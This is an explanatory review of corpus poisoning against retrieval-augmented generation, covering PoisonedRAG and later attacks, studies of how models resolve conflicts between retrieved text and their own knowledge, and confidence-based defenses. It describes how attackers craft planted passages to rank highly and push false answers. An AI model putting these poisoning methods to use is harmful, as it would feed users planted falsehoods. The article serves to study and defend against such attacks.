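# Weighing retrieved documents against a language model's own knowledge to resist corpus poisoning

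## What is corpus poisoning, and why check retrieved text against a model's own knowledge?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a corpus or the web and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Bing, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and many company help desks and internal search tools work this way. In a corpus poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the corpus so that the system retrieves them and the model gives the attacker's answer. One family of defenses compares the retrieved text with the model's parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what the model can state from its trained weights alone. If a page contradicts the answer the model would have given by itself, the page may be planted, or it may contain newer information than the model has.

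### How a RAG system reaches an answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", as Zou, Geng and colleagues do in *PoisonedRAG* (2025). An encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. A second encoder, sometimes the same one, has already done this for every text in the corpus. The retriever then scores each text T against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

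Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores (the "top-k"), and k is often five. The system puts those texts and the question into one prompt, and the language model, called the generator in this role, writes the answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) counts eight steps from query to answer, and in the last one the model draws on both the retrieved text and its own memory. If the corpus holds a Wikipedia passage on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, the model answers "Sam Altman". TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) still gives him that title.

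This procedure scores a text by how close it is to the question and doesn't check whether it is true, so a false sentence about OpenAI's chief executive can score as high as a true one.

People use retrieval despite that weakness because a model's own knowledge has worse gaps. That knowledge stops where the training data end, which was April 2023 for the version of GPT-4 that Zou and colleagues describe. Without documents, a model may give a confident wrong answer when asked for the COVID-19 case counts for 2024 or today's NASDAQ price, two examples from Arzanipour and colleagues. Its knowledge is also limited on specialised subjects and occasionally wrong about facts that never changed.

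Researchers measure what a model knows from memory by asking it questions without giving it any documents, which is called closed-book answering. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two mid-sized open models this way, then with clean documents, and then with one planted passage in the corpus. They used three standard question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one passage) and MS-MARCO (which is based on web pages). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

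| Model | Question set | No documents | Clean documents | One planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38 | 71 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 70 | 71 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS-MARCO | 75 | 79 | 28 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | HotpotQA | 57 | 78 | 28 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Natural Questions | 70 | 69 | 42 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MS-MARCO | 70 | 82 | 52 |

Retrieved documents nearly double Llama's score on HotpotQA but barely change it on Natural Questions, where Mistral loses a point. The question sets date from 2018 and 2019, years before either model, so they contain few facts too recent for the models to have learned. Closed-book scores would presumably be much closer to zero on questions about last week. The last column shows that the poisoned system does worse in every row than the same model with no documents, which is the argument for a defense.

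### The attack in PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of corpus poisoning against RAG. Their attacker picks some target questions and a target answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question about OpenAI, and adds a few short texts per question to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the other texts in the corpus, access the model's weights, or query the model. The attacker also has no access to the retriever in the black-box version of the attack, but has its parameters in the white-box version, as anyone would with a publicly released retriever.

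An attacker may be able to poison a corpus by ordinary means, such as editing Wikipedia or publishing a fake news item that a crawler picks up. In a company, an insider can add a page to the internal knowledge base. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k, or it never reaches the model. The passage must also lead the model to produce the target answer when it is the only context, which makes that answer more likely when other passages are present. Simpler attacks that met only one condition were less successful on Natural Questions. Copies of the question were retrieved every time, but the model gave the target answer for only 3% of the targeted questions. Persuasive false passages written without regard to retrieval succeeded for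 69%, because the retriever picked up only about half of them. The full attack, which joins text written for the retriever to text that carries the false claim, succeeded for 97%. In the running example, the false text is a few sentences of apparent news saying that Cook joined OpenAI as its chief executive in 2024 after a surprise change of leadership.

The main results are for five planted passages per question, in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions from each set. Across eight models, the black-box attack produced the attacker's answer on 88 to 99% of the questions. The models, all from 2023 or earlier, were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna.

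The success rate depends on the set-up. With five planted texts and five places in the top-k, planted texts filled between 89 and 100% of the places on average. The model therefore seldom received a passage that wasn't planted, so if the right answer was available at all, it was usually in the model's own knowledge. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, the success rate rose with that number and became very high once planted texts were the clear majority.

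Later attacks use fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, which is easier to place and harder to notice. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tried a single PoisonedRAG passage on more recent models and found the attacker's answer in 30 to 46% of GPT-5.5's responses and 40 to 66% of GPT-5.2's, depending on the question set. These tests used one passage where the earlier ones used five, and they kept only questions that the system had answered correctly beforehand, so the drop from above 90% doesn't show that models have improved. The older GPT-4o also did better than GPT-5.2, giving the attacker's answer in 25 to 44% of responses.

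Some evidence suggests that newer models within a family resist poisoning better. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of agents that work on security challenges, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some planted claims that Opus 4 had adopted, though newer models still adopted others. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites earlier work finding that systems built on Claude resist poisoning markedly better than others.

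Filters that ignore the content of a claim do little against corpus poisoning. Zou and colleagues reworded each question before retrieval so that the planted passages might no longer match it, but the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. They also tried filtering by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's wording is, but the false passages were written by GPT-4 and were as fluent as the genuine ones. Deleting duplicate texts had no effect because no two planted passages were identical. A planted passage differs from a genuine one in that its claim is false, and a system needs something to compare the claim with to detect this. It could use the model's own knowledge, which an attacker who can only write to the corpus cannot alter. It could also use the other retrieved documents, though the attacker may have written those as well.

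### Planted facts and planted instructions

An attacker can also use prompt injection, which in this setting means planting a document that gives the model an instruction, such as to output "Tim Cook" when asked the question about OpenAI. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its attack from prompt injection because its attack texts contain a false fact and no instruction.

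Planted instructions and planted facts require different defenses. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a model can't check it against its own knowledge. Defenders instead look for instructions in text that shouldn't contain them, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detect such text with few false alarms. A planted fact has the same form as any other sentence in the corpus. In Zou and colleagues' own tests on PaLM 2, planted facts succeeded more often than planted instructions on all three question sets, with rates of 97% and 62% on Natural Questions. But Zhurekbay and colleagues found a single instruction-style injection far more effective against GPT-5.2 than a single plain false passage. Checking retrieved text against the model's own knowledge is a defense against false facts, but a system that relies on it still needs protection against injected instructions.

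### What the measures count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when the corpus is not poisoned. As Zhou and colleagues point out, evaluating a defense requires both figures, because a model that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless. Papers use "clean accuracy" inconsistently, and Bin Munir and colleagues also apply it to correct answers under attack.

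Most studies compute attack success rate (ASR) by string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. Zou and colleagues also judged the outputs by reading them, and for the black-box attack the two measures agreed to within about five percentage points. Their set-up probably contributed to this agreement, because the planted texts displace everything else and the model is unlikely to mention an attacker's answer such as "Tim Cook" except as its own answer.

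String matching becomes an unreliable measure of attack success when one planted passage sits among honest ones. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested 100 HotpotQA questions with one PoisonedRAG passage per question and no defense. String matching counted 60 successful attacks. A second language model, which judged whether each output endorsed the planted answer, counted 35 and was unsure about 9 more. Dahal and Xiong also read by hand 20 answers that string matching had scored as new successes for the attacker under one defense. In 14 of them, the output mentioned the planted answer only to question or reject it. This matters for checks against a model's own knowledge, because a model that has compared two claims will often mention both. It may also explain why Zhou and colleagues report 27% correct answers and 81% successful attacks for Llama under attack on HotpotQA,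 which add up to 108%. Some outputs were presumably counted as both.

Different laboratories also report different attack success rates (ASRs) for similar tests, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. On HotpotQA, with one PoisonedRAG passage and Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou and colleagues report an ASR of 81%, while Zhurekbay and colleagues report 55%.

### Two sources, four cases

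A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved document and the model's memory, or between two retrieved documents. In the running example, if the top five texts include the old Wikipedia passage on Altman and one planted text about Cook, the documents conflict with each other. If all five are planted, they agree with each other and conflict only with the model's memory.

The model's memory and the retrieved document can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The lower row of the table covers a hypothetical situation in which OpenAI changed its chief executive after the model's training ended.

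| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Both give Altman. There is nothing to settle. | Memory gives Altman, the plant gives Cook. The check should reject the document. |
| **Memory wrong** | Memory gives Altman, the document gives the successor. The check should accept the document. | Memory gives Altman, the plant gives Cook, and the successor's name is in neither. Rejecting the document still leaves a wrong answer. |

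A check can fail by accepting a falsehood, which is what the attacker wants, or by rejecting a true document. The second error can happen when the world has changed and the model's memory is out of date, or when the document corrects something the model had wrong from the start. Bin Munir and colleagues found that their check also sometimes discarded clean passages merely because the phrasing differed from the model's own.

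A planted falsehood and a true update call for opposite decisions, but they look alike to the system because in both cases the document gives a different name from the one in the model's memory. The planted passage about Tim Cook is even written as an update, with a date later than the training data of the GPT-4 version that Zou and colleagues describe. A true report of a new chief executive would look the same to a model with that training data. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe this as a problem of deference, in which a model's tendency to yield to a coherent, authoritative document gives it the benefit of fresh information but also lets a planted passage override what it had right.

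The table of scores from Zhou and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how accuracy would change if a model ignored the documents and always answered from memory. For Llama on Natural Questions, accuracy would fall by one point when the corpus is clean and rise by 44 when an attacker has planted a passage for the question. On HotpotQA, it would fall by 33 points in the clean case and rise by 11 in the poisoned one. A check tries to do better than always using or always ignoring the documents by deciding case by case. It has to do so without advance information about whether the corpus is poisoned, and sometimes against an attacker who has written the passage with the check in mind.

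## Which does a model believe when a document contradicts what it knows?

A check on retrieved text is only worth adding if the model doesn't already do the job by itself. To find out, researchers ask a model a question closed-book, give it a document that supports a different answer, and ask again. Many of them report a memorization ratio:

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is how often the model gives the answer from its memory, and f_c is how often it gives the document's answer. The ratio excludes answers that match neither source. It is 0% when the model always follows the document and 100% when it never does. In most tests the ratio is low when the contradicting document is the only evidence, although the earliest of these studies suggested otherwise.

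### Swapping a name in a true passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date or number. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the sentence "The United States declared war on Germany". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Their main models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

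The model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the one trained on a set of news questions did so in up to 75%. The models rarely gave the swapped-in answer more than half the time, and many outputs matched neither answer. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions like those in the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

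Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault, because a model that ignores its documents can't pick up new facts. They also thought it might help a model resist a poisoned corpus that contains obviously false answers. When they replaced a date or number with the name of a person or place, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time.

The result depended heavily on training. These models were trained with one retrieved passage per question, and the less relevant those passages were, the more the models later relied on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with many passages per question relied on memory in less than 3.6% of cases on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

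### Writing a coherent false passage

Swapping a name also leaves clues to the original. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which fits everything in it except the swapped name.

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write the opposing passages from scratch. The model under test first answered each question without any documents and wrote a short background text to support its answer. They then picked a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT wrote a passage arguing for it. A separate model checked that each text supported its answer. They also gave the tested model its own background text and discarded the question if its answer changed, since that suggested it had no firm belief.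 This left between 3,787 and 9,544 questions per model from PopQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata, and a smaller number of true-or-false reasoning questions. The model chose between its own answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their own answers when names had been swapped in the passages, as the T5 models had, but gave them up when the passages were coherent. When the models saw two passages contradicting their answer and none supporting it, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or passages that didn't directly contradict the answer.

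These ratios reflect more than gullibility. The models were instructed to answer from the evidence, and the opposing passage was sometimes correct because the "memory" included wrong answers (GPT-4 was wrong on nearly half of PopQA).

When one passage supported the models' memory and another opposed it, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to prefer evidence that agrees with what one already believes. ChatGPT's 43% does not show a preference for memory, but it is far above 3.7%. One accurate passage among the planted ones can therefore make a large difference for a RAG system under attack.

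Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, repeated both conditions on a much larger scale. They altered 2.9 million claims from Wikidata and had Llama 3 70B write supporting texts in the style of Wikipedia, a book or the news. They tested twelve open models, counting only questions that a model could answer correctly both with and without help. Every model's ratio was below 50% when it saw only the opposing text and above 50% when it also saw a text supporting its own answer. The models followed the opposing text more often when the claim was about a future date or a namesake than when it was plain misinformation. That seems reasonable, because a claim that Elon Musk runs Google in 2035 doesn't contradict what the model knows about the present.

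*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) separates giving up a right answer from giving up a wrong one, which neither study above does. It tested eight models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, giving them three opposing passages per question. The passages were false when the model's own answer was right and true when it was wrong. ChatGPT kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones, the opposite of what a defender would want. On Natural Questions, it kept 18% of its right answers against false passages and 51% of its wrong answers against true ones. On TriviaQA, the figures were 20% and 39%.

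Jin and colleagues compare this tendency to keep wrong answers more often than right ones to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. But the gap was large only for ChatGPT. Llama 2 7B kept right and wrong answers equally often (13%), and the smallest model was more likely to keep right ones. ChatGPT's wordiness may have affected its result. Its closed-book answers exactly matched the reference for only 26% of the Natural Questions, though on average they contained 60% of the reference's words. Some answers counted as wrong may therefore have been right, depending on how strictly Jin and colleagues sorted them.

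### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models store far more knowledge than ChatGPT did in 2023, but they still tend to follow the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions and did not tell the models which source to use. One sentence gave the wrong director for a little-known film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

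These figures come from a preprint by a single independent researcher and probably overstate how readily models abandon what they know. The models couldn't answer some of the questions in the first place, and a third of all the questions concerned subjects with fewer than 400 Wikipedia page views a month. The scoring also used string matching, which can inflate the count. Still, on the third of questions whose subjects had the most page views, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

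Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found that models usually chose a wrong answer supported by an article, even on questions they knew. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. From 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health in an advanced exam set, they kept the 86 that were suitable and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong option. The results were similar on a question set built from the passages of Xie and colleagues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini's results were closer to those of the two open models.

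FaithEval was the exception, as all five models accepted its evidence less often than any other kind. Ming and colleagues built this benchmark, published in 2025, from evidence that contradicts common sense or widely accepted facts, and its subtitle gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows. The low acceptance fits the older finding that models resist glaring falsehoods. FaithEval tests whether a model stays faithful to the text it is given, so a model that rejects the marshmallow moon fails, although a defender against poisoning would count that answer as a success.

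Luo and colleagues also read the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning considerably more often than they mentioned it to the user. Overall, the models flagged a conflict in only about a third of their answers, although every prompt contained one. So reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the error, but the study doesn't measure how much worse the models would do without it. Neither 2026 study covers the newest flagship models of that autumn.

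### Documents that used to be right

All the opposing passages so far were fabricated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used recommendations that had once been correct. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals", each confirmed from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. Each item has a question, the current answer, the superseded answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

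Their measure ignores questions that the model gets wrong anyway:

P = (answers in E that become wrong once the outdated document is present) / (all answers in E)

Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53 of the medical questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 51. When the prompt only presented an old recommendation as retrieved documentation from a given year, Llama got 30% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, and Qwen got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction turned 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

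Outside medicine, the neutral document overturned 15 to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29 to 44% of Qwen's, depending on the domain. Ahmed and colleagues also tested larger versions of both models, instructing them to follow the document.

| Model, told to follow the document | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
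| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

The larger models did worse in medicine and better in software, so size alone didn't consistently protect them. GPT-5.5 answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly without documents, depending on the domain, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt produced that figure, but they report it directly after the results for models told to follow the document. It probably belongs to that condition and shouldn't be compared with the 30% and 37% measured with the neutral prompt. GPT-5.5 lost a much smaller share of its correct answers in the other domains, with 12 of 46 overturned in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

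An outdated recommendation may be harder to resist than an invented one. Because it was once standard advice, the training data presumably contain many texts that repeat it, so the document agrees with part of what the model has learned. Models also knew recent reversals of medical advice less reliably than older ones. Nearly all of the twelve models tested closed-book scored 94% or more on reversals settled years ago, but their scores on recent ones ranged from 61% to 90%.

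### What shifts the balance

**Plausibility.** In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A false document's polish seems to matter less than whether it contains clues to the right answer. Jeripity Venkata's bare one-sentence claims were not persuasively written, but they contained no such clues.

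Xie and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving models one passage that supported their own answer and one that contradicted it, then changing which came first. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when that passage came last. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and GPT-4 barely changed. An attacker who can influence the ranking would therefore need to know which model receives the results.

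Models tend to give the answer that more passages support. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT kept its own answer 86% of the time when two of three passages supported it and 30% when only one did. GPT-4's figures were 91% and 50%. Jin and colleagues found the same preference for the majority answer. This preference helps explain why the PoisonedRAG attack, which usually fills most of the five retrieved places with its own passages, succeeds so often.

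Prompt wording can affect how often a model follows a false document. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. Having the model answer first and then showing it the false sentence as a new source that disagrees lowered the rate to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84% for GPT-5.5. When told to use their own knowledge, models still followed the false sentence in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Ahmed and colleagues found that calling an outdated document "most current", without any instruction to follow it, raised Qwen's rate of overturned medical answers from 37% to 61% but made little difference to Llama.

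Models keep their own answers more often when the subject is well known. Given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept its answer 80% of the time on the most popular PopQA subjects. In Jeripity Venkata's answer-first test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of famous ones. Familiarity is a rough proxy for the model's confidence in its own answer, which the ClashEval benchmark tests directly.

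How often a fact changes may matter more than how famous it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are less likely to change a model's answer when a fact is changeable or disputed than when it is stable, and that this distinction predicts whether the answer changes better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA, but most of the facts in PopQA, such as who directed a film, never change. If the finding holds, models are least likely to accept documents about the facts that retrieval is supposed to keep current.

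Models that read images as well as text don't follow the document as readily. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini kept its own answer in 66% of multiple-choice questions and gave the document's in 27%. The gap was widest for questions about what a picture showed, such as a photograph of the Empire State Building that the text called the Eiffel Tower. For facts that a picture can't settle, such as a birth year, the model kept its own answer 54% of the time and gave the document's 43% of the time. Much of the resistance therefore probably comes from seeing the answer rather than remembering it.

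### Does knowing the answer protect a model?

Knowing the correct answer protects a model only partly, and least when a plausible false document is the only evidence. Ahmed and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both tested only questions that the models could answer, and false documents still overturned many of those answers. Llama and Qwen did keep roughly two-thirds of their correct medical answers under the neutral prompt. The protection grows when an accurate passage appears beside the false one. But the results of Jin and colleagues suggest that a model may keep its mistakes at least as firmly as its correct answers, so a stronger general preference for memory would also preserve errors.

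A model often knows the right answer but doesn't use it. Luo and colleagues found that the most common failure was to adopt the false answer without mentioning any conflict. When a model did mention the conflict, it was much more likely to keep its own answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes still adopted the false one. This suggests that prompting a model to compare the document with what it knows could help. The benefit may be smaller than this correlation suggests, because an implausible document is easier both to notice and to reject.

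## Can a model's confidence in its own answer decide which source to believe?

Since a model often knows the right answer and still adopts a false one from a document, some researchers take the choice away from it. They have the model answer the question closed-book, measure how confident it is in that answer, and apply a rule: keep the answer if the model is sure of it, otherwise take the document's. If a_m is the answer from memory, a_d the answer that the document supports, C the confidence in a_m, and τ a threshold, then

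final answer = a_m if C ≥ τ, otherwise a_d

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and a model answers "Sam Altman" with a confidence of 0.97 when asked who runs OpenAI (both numbers are invented). If a planted passage names Tim Cook, the rule correctly keeps Altman. Asked who directed a little-known film, the same model might have a confidence of only 0.30 and would take the name in the document. The rule works only if the model's confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong.

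### Ways of measuring confidence

The usual measure comes from token probabilities. A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns each a probability. For an answer with tokens t_1 to t_L to a question q, the confidence is typically the geometric mean of these probabilities:

C = exp[(1/L) Σ log p(t_i | q, t_1, …, t_(i−1))]

This requires only one extra closed-book answer, but the provider has to disclose the probabilities. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, couldn't get them for Anthropic's Claude models, so they measured agreement among repeated samples instead. They recorded the model's standard answer, drew 16 more answers with some randomness in the wording, and calculated the share that matched the standard one. This works with any model but requires many closed-book answers instead of one.

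An alternative that takes less compute is to show the model its own answer in a second pass and have it judge whether the answer is correct. The model can also state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few words to the output. It generates that percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two statistics to test how well token probabilities are calibrated. The expected calibration error groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The rule depends more on the AUROC, because a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of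 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

GPT-4o's calibration error ranged from 6.5 points on TriviaQA to 27.6 on questions from ClashEval, and its AUROC ranged from 72 to 86%. Llama 3 8B did somewhat worse, with errors of 14 to 24 points. Confidence in the answer a model gives after reading the document was far less informative, with an AUROC of 42 to 64% for GPT-4o. This is presumably because it mostly reflects whether the model has read the passage correctly, and a false passage can be as easy to read as a true one.

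Huang and colleagues also compared the measures by applying the rule with Llama 3 8B to a set of questions, each asked once with a true document and once with a false one. With a fixed threshold, the model answered 58.7% correctly using token probability and 55.7% using agreement among samples. After they tuned the threshold on separate questions, the figures were 60.6% and 60.7%, so the extra samples did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

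The second pass was weaker, at 54.1%. On TriviaQA, Llama approved 88% of its right answers but rejected only 37% of its wrong ones. On ClashEval it did little better than chance, approving 57% of its right answers and rejecting 51% of its wrong ones. Training it to judge its own answers helped on questions like those in the training data, but on ClashEval the trained model rejected nearly everything, including 88% of its right answers. None of these tests covered confidence that the model states as a percentage.

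### ClashEval

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how much models already take their own confidence into account. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug dosages, sports records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page, and an excerpt from that page served as the document. They then altered the answer in the document to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10 and moving years by up to a century in steps of 20 years. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

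Six models from 2024 or earlier answered each question with no document, with the original document, and with altered versions of it. The benchmark therefore includes cases where only the model's memory is right and cases where only the document is right. A model that always ignored its documents would do well on the first kind and fail the second.

When only its own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time and kept its own 33% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus adopted the false answer 31% of the time and kept its own 59%. Both models followed the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right, so Claude Opus's greater resistance to false answers didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

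Models followed the document less often the further its claim was from their own answer. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used for agitation, was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. An attacker can choose a plausible falsehood, so this tendency protects mainly against large accidental errors.

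The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues fitted a line for each subject and each model that disclosed token probabilities. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points. Even on the steepest line, going from no confidence to complete certainty would lower that rate by only 45 points. When prompted to use its reasonable judgment, GPT-4 followed documents less often, and its confidence had a larger effect.

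In a separate run, adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%. But it also lowered Claude Opus's accuracy when given a correct document, from 94% to 84%.

Wu and colleagues then used confidence more directly, with a token-probability correction that compares the model's confidence in its closed-book answer with its confidence in the answer it gives after reading the document, and keeps the answer with the higher score. But answers copied from a document nearly always have very high probabilities. In the running example, again with invented numbers, "Sam Altman" might score 0.97 from memory and "Tim Cook" 0.99 from the planted passage, so the correction would keep "Tim Cook".

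A calibrated version compares percentiles instead. If 0.97 is higher than 90% of the model's closed-book scores, while 0.99 is higher than only 60% of its scores with documents, this version chooses the closed-book answer, Altman. It raised accuracy on conflicts by about 14 to 16 points.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Followed a false document, before and after | Kept a wrong answer against a true document, before and after |
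|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 → 75 | 61 → 21 | 4 → 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 → 70 | 63 → 22 | 6 → 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 → 65 | 53 → 22 | 4 → 38 |

The error rates in the table are twice those that Wu and colleagues give for the correction, because their figures appear to count each kind of error against all conflicts, half of which had a false document and half a true one. The doubled rates show more clearly how the correction makes models reject more true documents, especially Llama, which went from rejecting almost none to rejecting more than a third. The gain in accuracy depends on the even mix of true and false documents. Wu and colleagues note that ClashEval contains far more document errors than ordinary use would, and if nearly all conflicts came from true documents, the correction could cause more errors than it prevents.

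### Situated faithfulness

Huang and colleagues use the term situated faithfulness for the ability to answer correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They ask each question once with a true document and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies:

SF = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) / 2

A false document can't help a model answer a question it couldn't answer on its own, so they cap the second figure at the model's closed-book accuracy. They used six question sets, including PopQA, ClashEval and FreshQA, which contains both stable and fast-changing facts. For most sets, GPT-4o edited a true document to make the false one. For a new set called RedditQA, they collected real Reddit posts with factual mistakes.

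They compared two ways to choose between the model's closed-book answer and the document's answer. In rule-based confidence reasoning, the choice follows a fixed rule, which can be the confidence threshold, the verdict of a second pass, or the token-probability correction. In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model chooses after a warning that the document may be wrong. In the implicit version, the model gives only a final answer. In the explicit version, it first produces both answers separately, then explains how it reached its own and whether the document is consistent with its stored knowledge.

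In the results for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, each method reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The first two columns are averages over the six question sets.

| Method | True document | False document | Situated faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 59 | 59 | 59.0 |
| Plain prompt with the document | 93 | 10 | 51.7 |
| Token-probability correction | 90 | 27 | 58.4 |
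| Second pass | 80 | 50 | 65.0 |
| Keep the answer if confident | 81 | 52 | 66.9 |
| Self-guided, implicit | 92 | 46 | 68.9 |
| Self-guided, explicit | 87 | 52 | 69.5 |

The confidence rule raised accuracy with false documents from 10% to 52% but lowered it by 12 points with true ones. The implicit self-guided prompt gave most of that protection and lost only 2 points with true documents, so it is the better choice for a system whose documents are usually right. It also uses less compute than every other method in the table except the plain prompt and the memory-only baseline, because it needs no separate closed-book answer.

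Part of its effect may come from putting the question before the document. In a preliminary test with false documents, GPT-4o mini answered 48% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the question came first and 33% when the document came first.

For GPT-4o, the plain prompt scored 53.9%, the confidence rule 74.3% and the best self-guided method about 78%. But GPT-4o would have scored 70.8% by ignoring the documents, so the confidence rule beat memory alone by less than 4 points.

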